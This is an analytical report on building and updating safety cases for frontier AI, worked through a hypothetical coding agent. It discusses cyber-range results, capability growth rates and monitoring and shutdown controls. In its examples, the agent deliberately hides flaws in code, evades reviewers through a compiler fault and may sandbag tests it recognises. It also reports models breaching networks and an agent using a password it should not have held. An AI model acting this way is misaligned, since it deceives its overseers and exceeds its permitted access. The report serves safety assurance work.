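However, the network limits do not protect against a flaw hidden in code that customers will run. For that pathway, the company still has only the capability and behaviour legs, plus whatever its engineers can find by reading the code. The company therefore has to check which legs cover each way agent A could cause harm before counting the legs in a portfolio.

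## How long an argument stays valid as capabilities grow

The company has checked which legs cover which harms for only one version of agent A, used in one way, and its claim covers only six months. Outside those limits, the company has no argument that agent A is safe, although agent A may still be safe.

The author of a safety argument has to decide what counts as the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how safety engineers draw a boundary around the parts the designer controls and then state the conditions in which those parts will operate. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things it can't control. The boundary also determines which changes people notice. If agent A's company counts only the model as the system, connecting the model to a new tool won't look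 like a change.

### Changes that end the argument early

Several kinds of change can make a safety case out of date before its period ends:

| Change | Example for agent A | What the company has to re-examine |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier of the underlying model sends an update | Every test result |
| Better elicitation | Someone publishes a more effective way to prompt the model | Claims that agent A can't do something |
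| New tool | Agent A can now install software on customers' machines | Limits on access, and any ability the tool might supply |
| New users | The company starts selling agent A to the public | Claims that depend on who gives the instructions and who checks the work |
| Incident | An engineer finds that agent A used a password it should not have had | The claim that this contradicts, and the tests that missed it |

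A model can change while its name stays the same. *The Last Ones* is a simulated attack on a company network that the UK's AI Security Institute uses as a test. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview solved it in six of ten attempts, while the earlier checkpoint solved it in three of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance. But the newer checkpoint also solved a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had solved it at all. Barrett and colleagues raised the same problem in their review of Google DeepMind's case.

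An incident can reopen a judgement about a model even when the model has not changed. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought the company might already have passed its own red lines. But OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as below its highest threshold for cyber capability. Either way, the incident was evidence about what the models could do in real conditions, and any safety case for them would have had to take it into account.

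### A test that no model passed, until two did

The clearest recent example of a short-lived claim comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks used to measure how far a model can get with an attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, a 32-step range representing a small, weakly defended company. UK AISI reported that it averaged 22 steps across its attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

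The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in the earlier ranges, the testers planted no weakness for a model to find.

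AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the Zero Energy range in any attempt, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 76%. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

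The test conditions favoured the models in some ways. No defenders were responding to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, which is appropriate for testing an inability argument, but the results don't show how much a member of the public could achieve with the safeguards on.

A developer could have used this range to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol can't break into a well-defended network without human help. The later results don't make that claim false. But it would be a mistake to reuse the argument for GPT-6 Astra just because the two models have the same developer and purpose.

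The time allowed for each run matters as much as the choice of model. Constantin gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's successful runs, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's. If the testers had stopped every run after a day, they would have recorded at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes as failures. A developer relying on those shorter runs would have had a plausible inability argument that longer runs would have refuted.

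The security company Irregular tested two of the same models on different tasks and found a less abrupt change. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges it rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. So GPT-6 Astra was about two to four times better at many things, and that was enough to go from never succeeding to always succeeding on a long attack that requires all of them.

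### What a doubling time implies for a safety case

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers testers could check.

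Suppose that a developer believes its models would become dangerous at a time horizon *M* times longer than the one it has measured. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the developer's successive models will reach the dangerous level after

*t* = *D* × log₂(*M*)

months. With *D* at 3.6, a twofold margin lasts 3.6 months and a tenfold margin lasts 12. Over agent A's six-month period, the horizon of the newest models would grow by a factor of about 3.2.

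The formula applies to a company that keeps replacing its model. If agent A's company keeps the same version for six months, other developers' releases don't make that version more capable. Better prompts and tools still may, which is why Buhl and colleagues added a margin for a year of such improvements. METR's doubling time gives no estimate of how large that margin should be.

Estimates of the doubling time also change. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that time horizons on cybersecurity tasks were doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too. A developer with a tenfold margin would have expected it to last about 27 months under the first estimate and 16 under the second. The February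 estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, while the institute let models use up to 100 million on *The Last Ones*, so an attacker who uses more tokens might get more from a model than the estimate suggests.

The time horizon of any particular model is much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would move the date on which a model reaches a given level by more than four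 months.

Horizons measured on software tasks may also be a poor guide to other abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. If a route to severe harm requires good judgement about ill-defined problems, the software trend may suggest that models could follow it sooner than they actually could.

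### Thresholds and margins

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which the developer has promised to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards during development too for a model that reaches Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

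A safety margin is the distance between what the developer has measured and the level at which harm becomes possible. A threshold without a margin works only if the developer notices at once when it is crossed and already has the safeguards ready. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares relying on such a threshold to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover also accepts that developers could stop for too long, which would delay the benefits of AI and might let a hostile country get ahead.

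OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of acting with a small margin. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold. It restricted the model's network access, started monitoring all its agentic uses and paused any work that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI gained about three and a half weeks by acting before it had proof. But the model already existed, and OpenAI had to pause some work, which implies that people had been using the model without adequate controls.

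No margin in success rates would have been large enough to survive the sudden jump on Zero Energy, where the rate went from zero to 100%. You can't tell from a score of zero how close a model is to succeeding, and even ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%.

Partial progress is more informative, but averages can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one successful run. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of *The Last Ones* on average, and a developer might have treated the other half as a safety margin. Mythos Preview, the next model to set a record, averaged only six more steps but completed the whole attack three times.

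Time horizons allow a rough calculation. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a jump from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That is a factor of 2.4, when a doubling time of 3.6 months would predict 1.6. Suppose that a developer reviews its safety case every three months and wants its margin to cover three months of ordinary growth (a factor of 1.8), a jump that exceeds the trend by as much as this one did (1.5), and a measurement error of 2.3:

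1.8 × 1.5 × 2.3 ≈ 6

By this calculation, a developer whose model has a ten-hour horizon would need good reason to think that danger begins above 60 hours. The calculation relies on a noisy estimate of a single jump, as the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and a larger jump is possible. The developer can also calculate margins only for abilities it measures, so it would have none for an emergent ability missing from its list.

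There are two further reasons to leave a margin. The first is that users will get more out of a model than its developer can, as Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued about an early version of OpenAI's policy. The second is that people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a developer that waits until everyone agrees will act late. For example, Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that makes capabilities progress twice as fast as its fastest earlier sustained rate. In November 2026, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) read METR's investigation of Anthropic as evidence that the company had already met it.

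### Keeping a safety case up to date

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the developers' safety policies it examined typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards. But a new test result can't update the safety argument unless someone works out which claims depended on the old one. Buhl and colleagues consider it an open research question when and how to update a frontier AI safety case after deployment.

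A dynamic safety case is an attempt to organise this work. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced the term and applied it to adaptive systems, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). They proposed connecting system monitoring to changes in the safety argument, as *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) explains. In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, with indicators linked to claims, triggers for review and partly automated updates.

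A safety performance indicator is a measurement that shows whether a claim still holds. Aviation has long used such indicators, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires them. Suppose that agent A's company claims that its engineers catch at least 95% of security flaws in agent A's code. It could handle this claim as follows:

1. Each week, the company plants known flaws in a sample of changes and counts how many the engineers find. This is the indicator.
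2. It sets a limit in advance, for example that a review must begin if the engineers find fewer than 97%. The gap between 97% and 95% is a small margin.
3. When the indicator crosses the limit, the company treats the claim as doubtful, along with every claim above it that relies on it.
4. Someone decides whether to restrict agent A while the company investigates, and then either repairs the argument or withdraws the claim.

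Software can do part of the third step. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a tool for automated driving that finds the part of an argument affected by a change and reruns the relevant tests. If the new results match the old ones, it may not need to recheck the claims further up the argument, which saves a lot of work in a large case. In ordinary practice, engineers trace the effects of changes mostly by hand, and *ACCESS* (2024) cites a finding that some have no record of which evidence supports which claim.

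Rerunning a test is easier to automate than judging what the result means. If agent A still fails its hacking tests after an update, the software will keep the claim that the agent is unable to hack, even though the new version may be better at recognising tests and could be failing them on purpose. The developer should therefore link the claim to a measure of evaluation awareness as well as to the test score.

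Indicators are also better at detecting gradual decline than sudden change. The planted flaws could reveal that engineers were becoming careless, but would not reveal a new kind of flaw that agent A had learned to write, because the company can plant only flaws it knows about. For severe, fast harms, the company also needs signs that appear before any incident, such as progress on easier cyber ranges.

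### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

A safety argument goes out of date especially quickly during reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. The model changes throughout training, so an argument written at the start is soon about an earlier version of the model.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI safety cases can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This is a reason to expect each argument to stay valid only briefly, and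 to doubt evidence collected at one level and reused at the next.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the documentation covers how OpenAI trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders review the result, and each of them can veto the run.

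The guidelines also contain triggers for pausing training. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. These rules are valuable because they settle the response before anyone has to decide under pressure whether a new doubt is serious enough. They still depend on somebody finding the problem and recognising that it affects the argument.

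In September OpenAI was still putting these practices into effect. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes what it had done since. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI also says that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

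Most of the measures in force limit what a model can reach or how long it can act before someone stops it, so an argument based on them should stay valid longer than one based on a test score. More capable models can still make these measures inadequate. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. A model that can break into a hardened network directly challenges any argument based on network limits.

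At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each successive capability threshold. It did not specify where the thresholds would be or how a developer would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Without those details, nobody can say how much margin the proposal would leave.

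### How each kind of argument absorbs a change

If agent A's company replaces the underlying model in the fourth month, it must quickly find out which parts of its safety argument are still valid.

When the model changes, a company that wrote its case from the top down can follow the lines on the diagram from each old test report up to the claims that rely on it. The inability branch needs new tests. The branch on network limits may need only a check that the limits would hold against a stronger agent. But the side-claim that the company has listed every pathway rests on people's knowledge of the old model, not on a test report, so a search for outdated reports would miss it. The company should reopen that side-claim every time the model changes.

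With a record of defeaters, the company can check whether its reason for closing each doubt still applies. For example, the old model made no progress after ten hours, so the company may have dismissed the doubt that testers gave agent A too little time. But the new model might succeed after 40 hours. Under Assurance 2.0, reopening that doubt leaves the top claim unsupported until the company has dealt with it. This is the safest default of the approaches, but it works only if the company recorded why it closed each doubt and for which version.

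A risk report has fewer fixed connections between its evidence and its conclusion, so updating it means reviewing all the evidence again and rebuilding the argument. This takes longer, but it may uncover a change in the logs that no existing claim or doubt would have led anyone to check. Until the next report is ready, readers have only the old rating. Anthropic's February and August 2026 reports were six months apart, long enough for time horizons to grow about threefold at METR's rate. A company that uses risk reports therefore needs to say which events will make it withdraw a rating before the next report is ready.

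## One claim argued four ways

Agent A's company could write its safety argument four times, with the same claim and the same evidence each time. The company and all its figures are hypothetical. Its claim is that version 3 of agent A, in six months of internal use, will not write code that exposes customers' data or stops their systems for more than a day. It has three items of evidence:

- Testers told agent A to hide a security flaw in each of 40 code changes, and the company's engineers found all 40.
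- Agent A never tried to do harm in 1,000 scenarios that gave it an obvious chance.
- Nobody recorded a severe incident in two million sessions.

### Dividing the claim by pathway

An author working from the top down lists the ways agent A's code could cause severe harm, and writes a subclaim for each:

- Agent A's code will not cause severe harm during the six months.
  - Agent A will not write a serious flaw by mistake.
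    - Evidence: the logs.
  - Agent A will not deliberately hide a flaw in the source code.
    - Evidence: the capability tests and the behaviour tests.
  - Outsiders will not make agent A write harmful code by planting instructions in files it reads.
    - No evidence.
  - Changes from separate sessions will not combine into something harmful.
    - No evidence.
  - There are no other pathways.
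    - No evidence.

Three of the five branches are empty, so the company has not established its claim. It can work on two of them now by planting instructions in test files and having engineers review changes from several sessions together. The last branch is the side-claim that the list is complete, which no single test could settle.

### Trying to show that agent A is dangerous

An author working from doubts starts with the opposite claim and tries to refute it:

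- Agent A's code will cause severe harm during the six months.
  - Doubts that the evidence removes:
    - Agent A already causes severe harm regularly. (The logs show no sign of this.)
    - Agent A does harm whenever it gets an obvious chance. (It never tried to in the behaviour tests.)
    - The testers examined an earlier version. (Their reports give the version number.)
  - Doubts that the evidence leaves:
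    - Agent A let the engineers find the 40 flaws.
    - Customers are already running a serious flaw that nobody has found.
    - An outsider could plant instructions in a file that agent A reads.
  - Doubts that nobody can test directly:
    - Agent A will behave differently when a rare opportunity arises that nobody foresaw.
    - Agent A has a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of.

The company has dealt with three of the eight doubts, but whether it can test the other five matters more than that count. It could investigate three of them, for example by training agent A to hide flaws and seeing whether it gets better at hiding them. It can't test the other two, so it can only limit the damage agent A could do if those doubts were justified.

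### Starting from two million sessions

An evidence-led author begins with the logs and asks what they show. This outline runs from the evidence to the conclusion:

- Nobody recorded a severe incident in two million sessions.
  - If people would have noticed every incident, the rate is below 1.5 per million sessions, with 95% confidence.
    - If future sessions resemble past ones, the next two million will bring at most three severe incidents on average.
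      - The logs therefore don't establish that agent A will cause no severe harm.

The figure of 1.5 per million comes from the rule of three. If every session independently has the same chance *p* of a severe incident, the chance of none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

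The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were at this upper bound, the next two million sessions would have a 95% chance of including at least one severe incident. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the logs alone are not enough to establish that.

By the same rule, the smaller tests prove little. Even if agent A did its best in the 40 trials, the engineers could miss up to about 7% of its hidden flaws. The top-down author could attach those trials to a branch without noticing this limit.

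The bound applies to future sessions only if they have the same mix of tasks, tools and users, and the same version of agent A. Suppose the company now lets agent A work on its payment software, and 1% of the next two million sessions involve that work. The old logs contain no such sessions, so they put no limit on the risk. If one in 1,000 of these 20,000 sessions caused a severe incident, there would be 20 incidents.

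Medical researchers face a similar problem when a drug trial finds no harmful effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. If agent A's company would notice only half of all severe incidents, the bound doubles to 3 per million, or six in the next two million sessions. Because an attacker may take a year to find a flaw, last month's sessions provide little evidence about this danger.

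### Combining the capability and behaviour tests

A multi-leg argument could use the two kinds of test as follows:

- Agent A will not deliberately cause severe harm through its code.
  - Capability leg: it can't hide a flaw from the engineers.
    - Evidence: the engineers found all 40 flaws.
  - Behaviour leg: it would not try to.
    - Evidence: it did no harm in 1,000 scenarios.
  - Possible shared flaw: agent A recognises tests and changes its behaviour.

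This claim is narrower than the company's, because neither leg rules out mistakes. The company would still need a separate argument about those.

Suppose that each of two legs has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the legs were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. If half of each leg's 10% instead comes from a shared flaw that defeats both legs at once, that chance rises to about 5.3%.

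Better tests of the same kind would hardly help. Halving the chance of all the other faults would lower the figure only to about 5.1%, while halving the chance of the shared flaw would lower it to about 2.8%.

### An ability that nobody listed

In the fourth month, the company updates agent A to version 4. The new version can exploit a fault in the company's compiler to write source code that looks correct but becomes dangerous when compiled. The engineers read only the source code, so they would find nothing wrong. Nobody in the company knows about this ability.

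The company repeats its capability tests. It tells version 4 to hide flaws in 40 changes, and version 4 uses the compiler to hide the flaws in several of them. The testers look for flaws in the source code, find none in those changes, and record that agent A failed to write one, so the results look as good as before.

| Argument | What it shows after the update | What it misses | What the company wrongly keeps |
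|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | Which claims rely on tests of version 3 | The compiler pathway, which is not on the list | Its confidence in the engineers' review, after the repeat tests |
| Defeater-driven | The doubt about an earlier version is open again | Where to look for an unknown ability | Its answer to that doubt, after the repeat tests |
| Evidence-led | Odd behaviour in the new logs, if anyone reads them | The ability, if the company only counts incidents | The bound of 1.5 incidents per million sessions |
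| Multi-leg | The claim may still be true if agent A would not try to do harm | The failure of the capability leg | The 5.3% figure |

Different wording would not have fixed the top-down argument. A branch worded "no hidden flaw will get past the engineers" would have covered the compiler pathway, but its evidence would still have come from tests that checked only source code.

The defeater-driven author did list the danger, as an ability nobody had thought of. That doubt was justified but too general to lead anyone to examine the compiler. A more useful record would have included the assumption behind each dismissed doubt, as *Defeater Cards* recommends, so that reviewers would know when to reconsider the doubt. In trusting its engineers, the company assumed that the code they read did the same thing as the program customers ran. Someone who knew about compilers might have challenged that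 assumption if the company had written it down.

The evidence-led author has the best chance of noticing something new, such as logs that might show version 4 has started reading lists of known compiler faults. But an author who only counts incidents could be badly misled by pooling versions. After 100,000 sessions with version 4 and no incidents, the combined record of 2.1 million sessions gives an upper bound on the incident rate of about 1.4 per million sessions, while the version 4 sessions alone give a bound of 30 per million.

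But discarding all the old sessions may be wasteful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) offer a compromise for self-driving vehicles in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. In their example, a vehicle has driven safely in winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer conditions are no more dangerous. They calculate the lowest confidence in the vehicle's safety that is consistent with this and a few other stated beliefs. By this measure, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The benefit also levels off, so even a huge number of old scenarios can't make up for a lack of new ones.

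The vehicle stays the same in that example. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a related method that also covers new versions of a vehicle. In either case, the assessor needs a justified belief about how the new risk compares with the old one. Agent A's company might reasonably believe that version 4 is no more dangerous than version 3, because the tests gave the same results. That belief would be wrong, and the error would carry through to the conclusion of the calculation.

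The multi-leg argument still offers some protection if the behaviour leg is sound. Suppose the company later learns that the capability leg was wrong, but not why. Under the earlier figures, the chance that the behaviour leg is also wrong rises from 10% to about 53%, because agent A may have recognised both kinds of test. If the company traces the failure to the compiler and finds that it had nothing to do with recognising tests, the chance returns to 10%. The company therefore needs to find out why one leg failed before deciding how far to trust the other.

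### Differences in logic and differences in habit

The top-down and defeater-driven arguments differ mostly in the questions their authors habitually ask. One author listed harmful combinations of changes, and the other suspected agent A of letting the engineers find its flaws. Either could have put both points in the outline. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, Assurance 2.0 interprets positive and negative arguments in the same way, and authors simply try to support the positive ones and refute the negative ones.

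A reader of a finished case may not even be able to tell how its author worked. The Assurance 2.0 software can hide refuted defeaters, partly because some people think reviewers should judge the final argument on its own. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar, who calls an assurance argument "a brief, not a debate". Hiding the refuted defeaters makes the argument easier to read, but the company will need them when it updates agent A.

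In the multi-leg argument, one sound leg is enough to support the claim, whereas every branch of the top-down argument has to hold.

The evidence-led argument also concludes with a limit on how often severe incidents happen, while the company claims that there will be none. A single incident would refute the company's claim but only raise the limit. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's software testing example, one failure raises the number of successful demands that the assessor needs from 4,603 to 6,635. The same failure would refute a separate claim that the program has no faults.

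### Using the four approaches together

The company can combine the approaches in this order:

1. Write down the claim, the version, the period and the events that would end the argument early. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating what observed behaviour would make a safety case invalid, because developers are often trying to build the very abilities that would undermine it.
2. Ask several people, including outsiders, to list pathways separately and then compare their lists. Barrett and colleagues suggest that outsiders do this before they see the developer's list, so that it doesn't influence them.
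3. Write down what each item of evidence shows and how it could mislead. Someone should also read a sample of the logs without looking for anything in particular.
4. Arrange the claims in a top-down outline and mark the empty branches. If an essential branch is empty, fill it before doing more detailed work. Barrett and colleagues say that, with closer contact, they could have rejected Google DeepMind's case early and asked for the missing information.
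5. Ask people who did not write the outline to look for doubts. For each doubt they dismiss, they should record the reason and the assumption behind it. For each open doubt, they should say what evidence would settle it.
6. Add another leg where an important doubt remains and a different kind of evidence is available. For hidden flaws, a security team could attack the finished program without relying on the source code. This might have revealed the compiler flaw even though nobody had thought of it.
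7. Start with limited use and expand it as evidence accumulates. After an update, count the new version's sessions separately and return to step 3.

The claim comes first so that the company can't fit it to the results. People list pathways before studying the evidence so that they also consider dangers the company has not measured. Someone reads the logs before anyone writes an outline because the outline would influence what they notice.

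Diemert and colleagues show how to plan for the missing evidence in step 5. In their example, the doubt is that a sorting program has a defect. Code inspection and tests give moderate confidence that it has none, and a formal proof would raise this to high. They mark the proof as unavailable but leave it in the diagram, so readers can see what would strengthen the argument.

The company should also be willing to remove a weak branch. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, there is good reason to drop the inability branch from RobotCorp's case, which relies mainly on safeguards. That would save the effort of defending the branch, provided no other part of the case depends on it.

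In step 7, the company could borrow "confidence bootstrapping" from work on self-driving vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how the operator deploys the system in stages and makes cautious predictions about a limited future period. Safe operation then improves the predictions, and the early limits contain the risk.

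The update also needs its own argument. A template by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) has separate claims that the agreed changes are adequate and that the developer has implemented and deployed them correctly. For version 4, the company could not support the first claim without asking what else the update had changed.

No published study reports how much work the whole procedure takes, but two examples give a rough idea. The CERN argument took about 92 person-days, or about four and a half person-months. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues consider this negligible beside the protection system's estimated cost of $200 million. They also report that CERN's experts could add only a handful of doubts. Barrett and colleagues' review took four person-months. Together, these figures suggest that writing a case and reviewing it once takes eight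 or nine person-months.

Agent A's company should expect to need more effort than the CERN team, which worked from existing documents about a designed system. The company would have to run new tests and interview its engineers. Full assurance can also take far more work than writing the argument. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a safety-critical system for the Paris RER railway that had about 20,000 lines of code and took 100 person-years of safety assurance.

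Time may be a bigger problem than cost. Barrett and colleagues' part-time review took three months. If agent A's company began a review at that pace after the update in the fourth month, it would finish in the seventh, after the six-month claim had expired. The company would need reviewers who could work full-time on the parts the update affects, and it could keep using version 3 until they finished.
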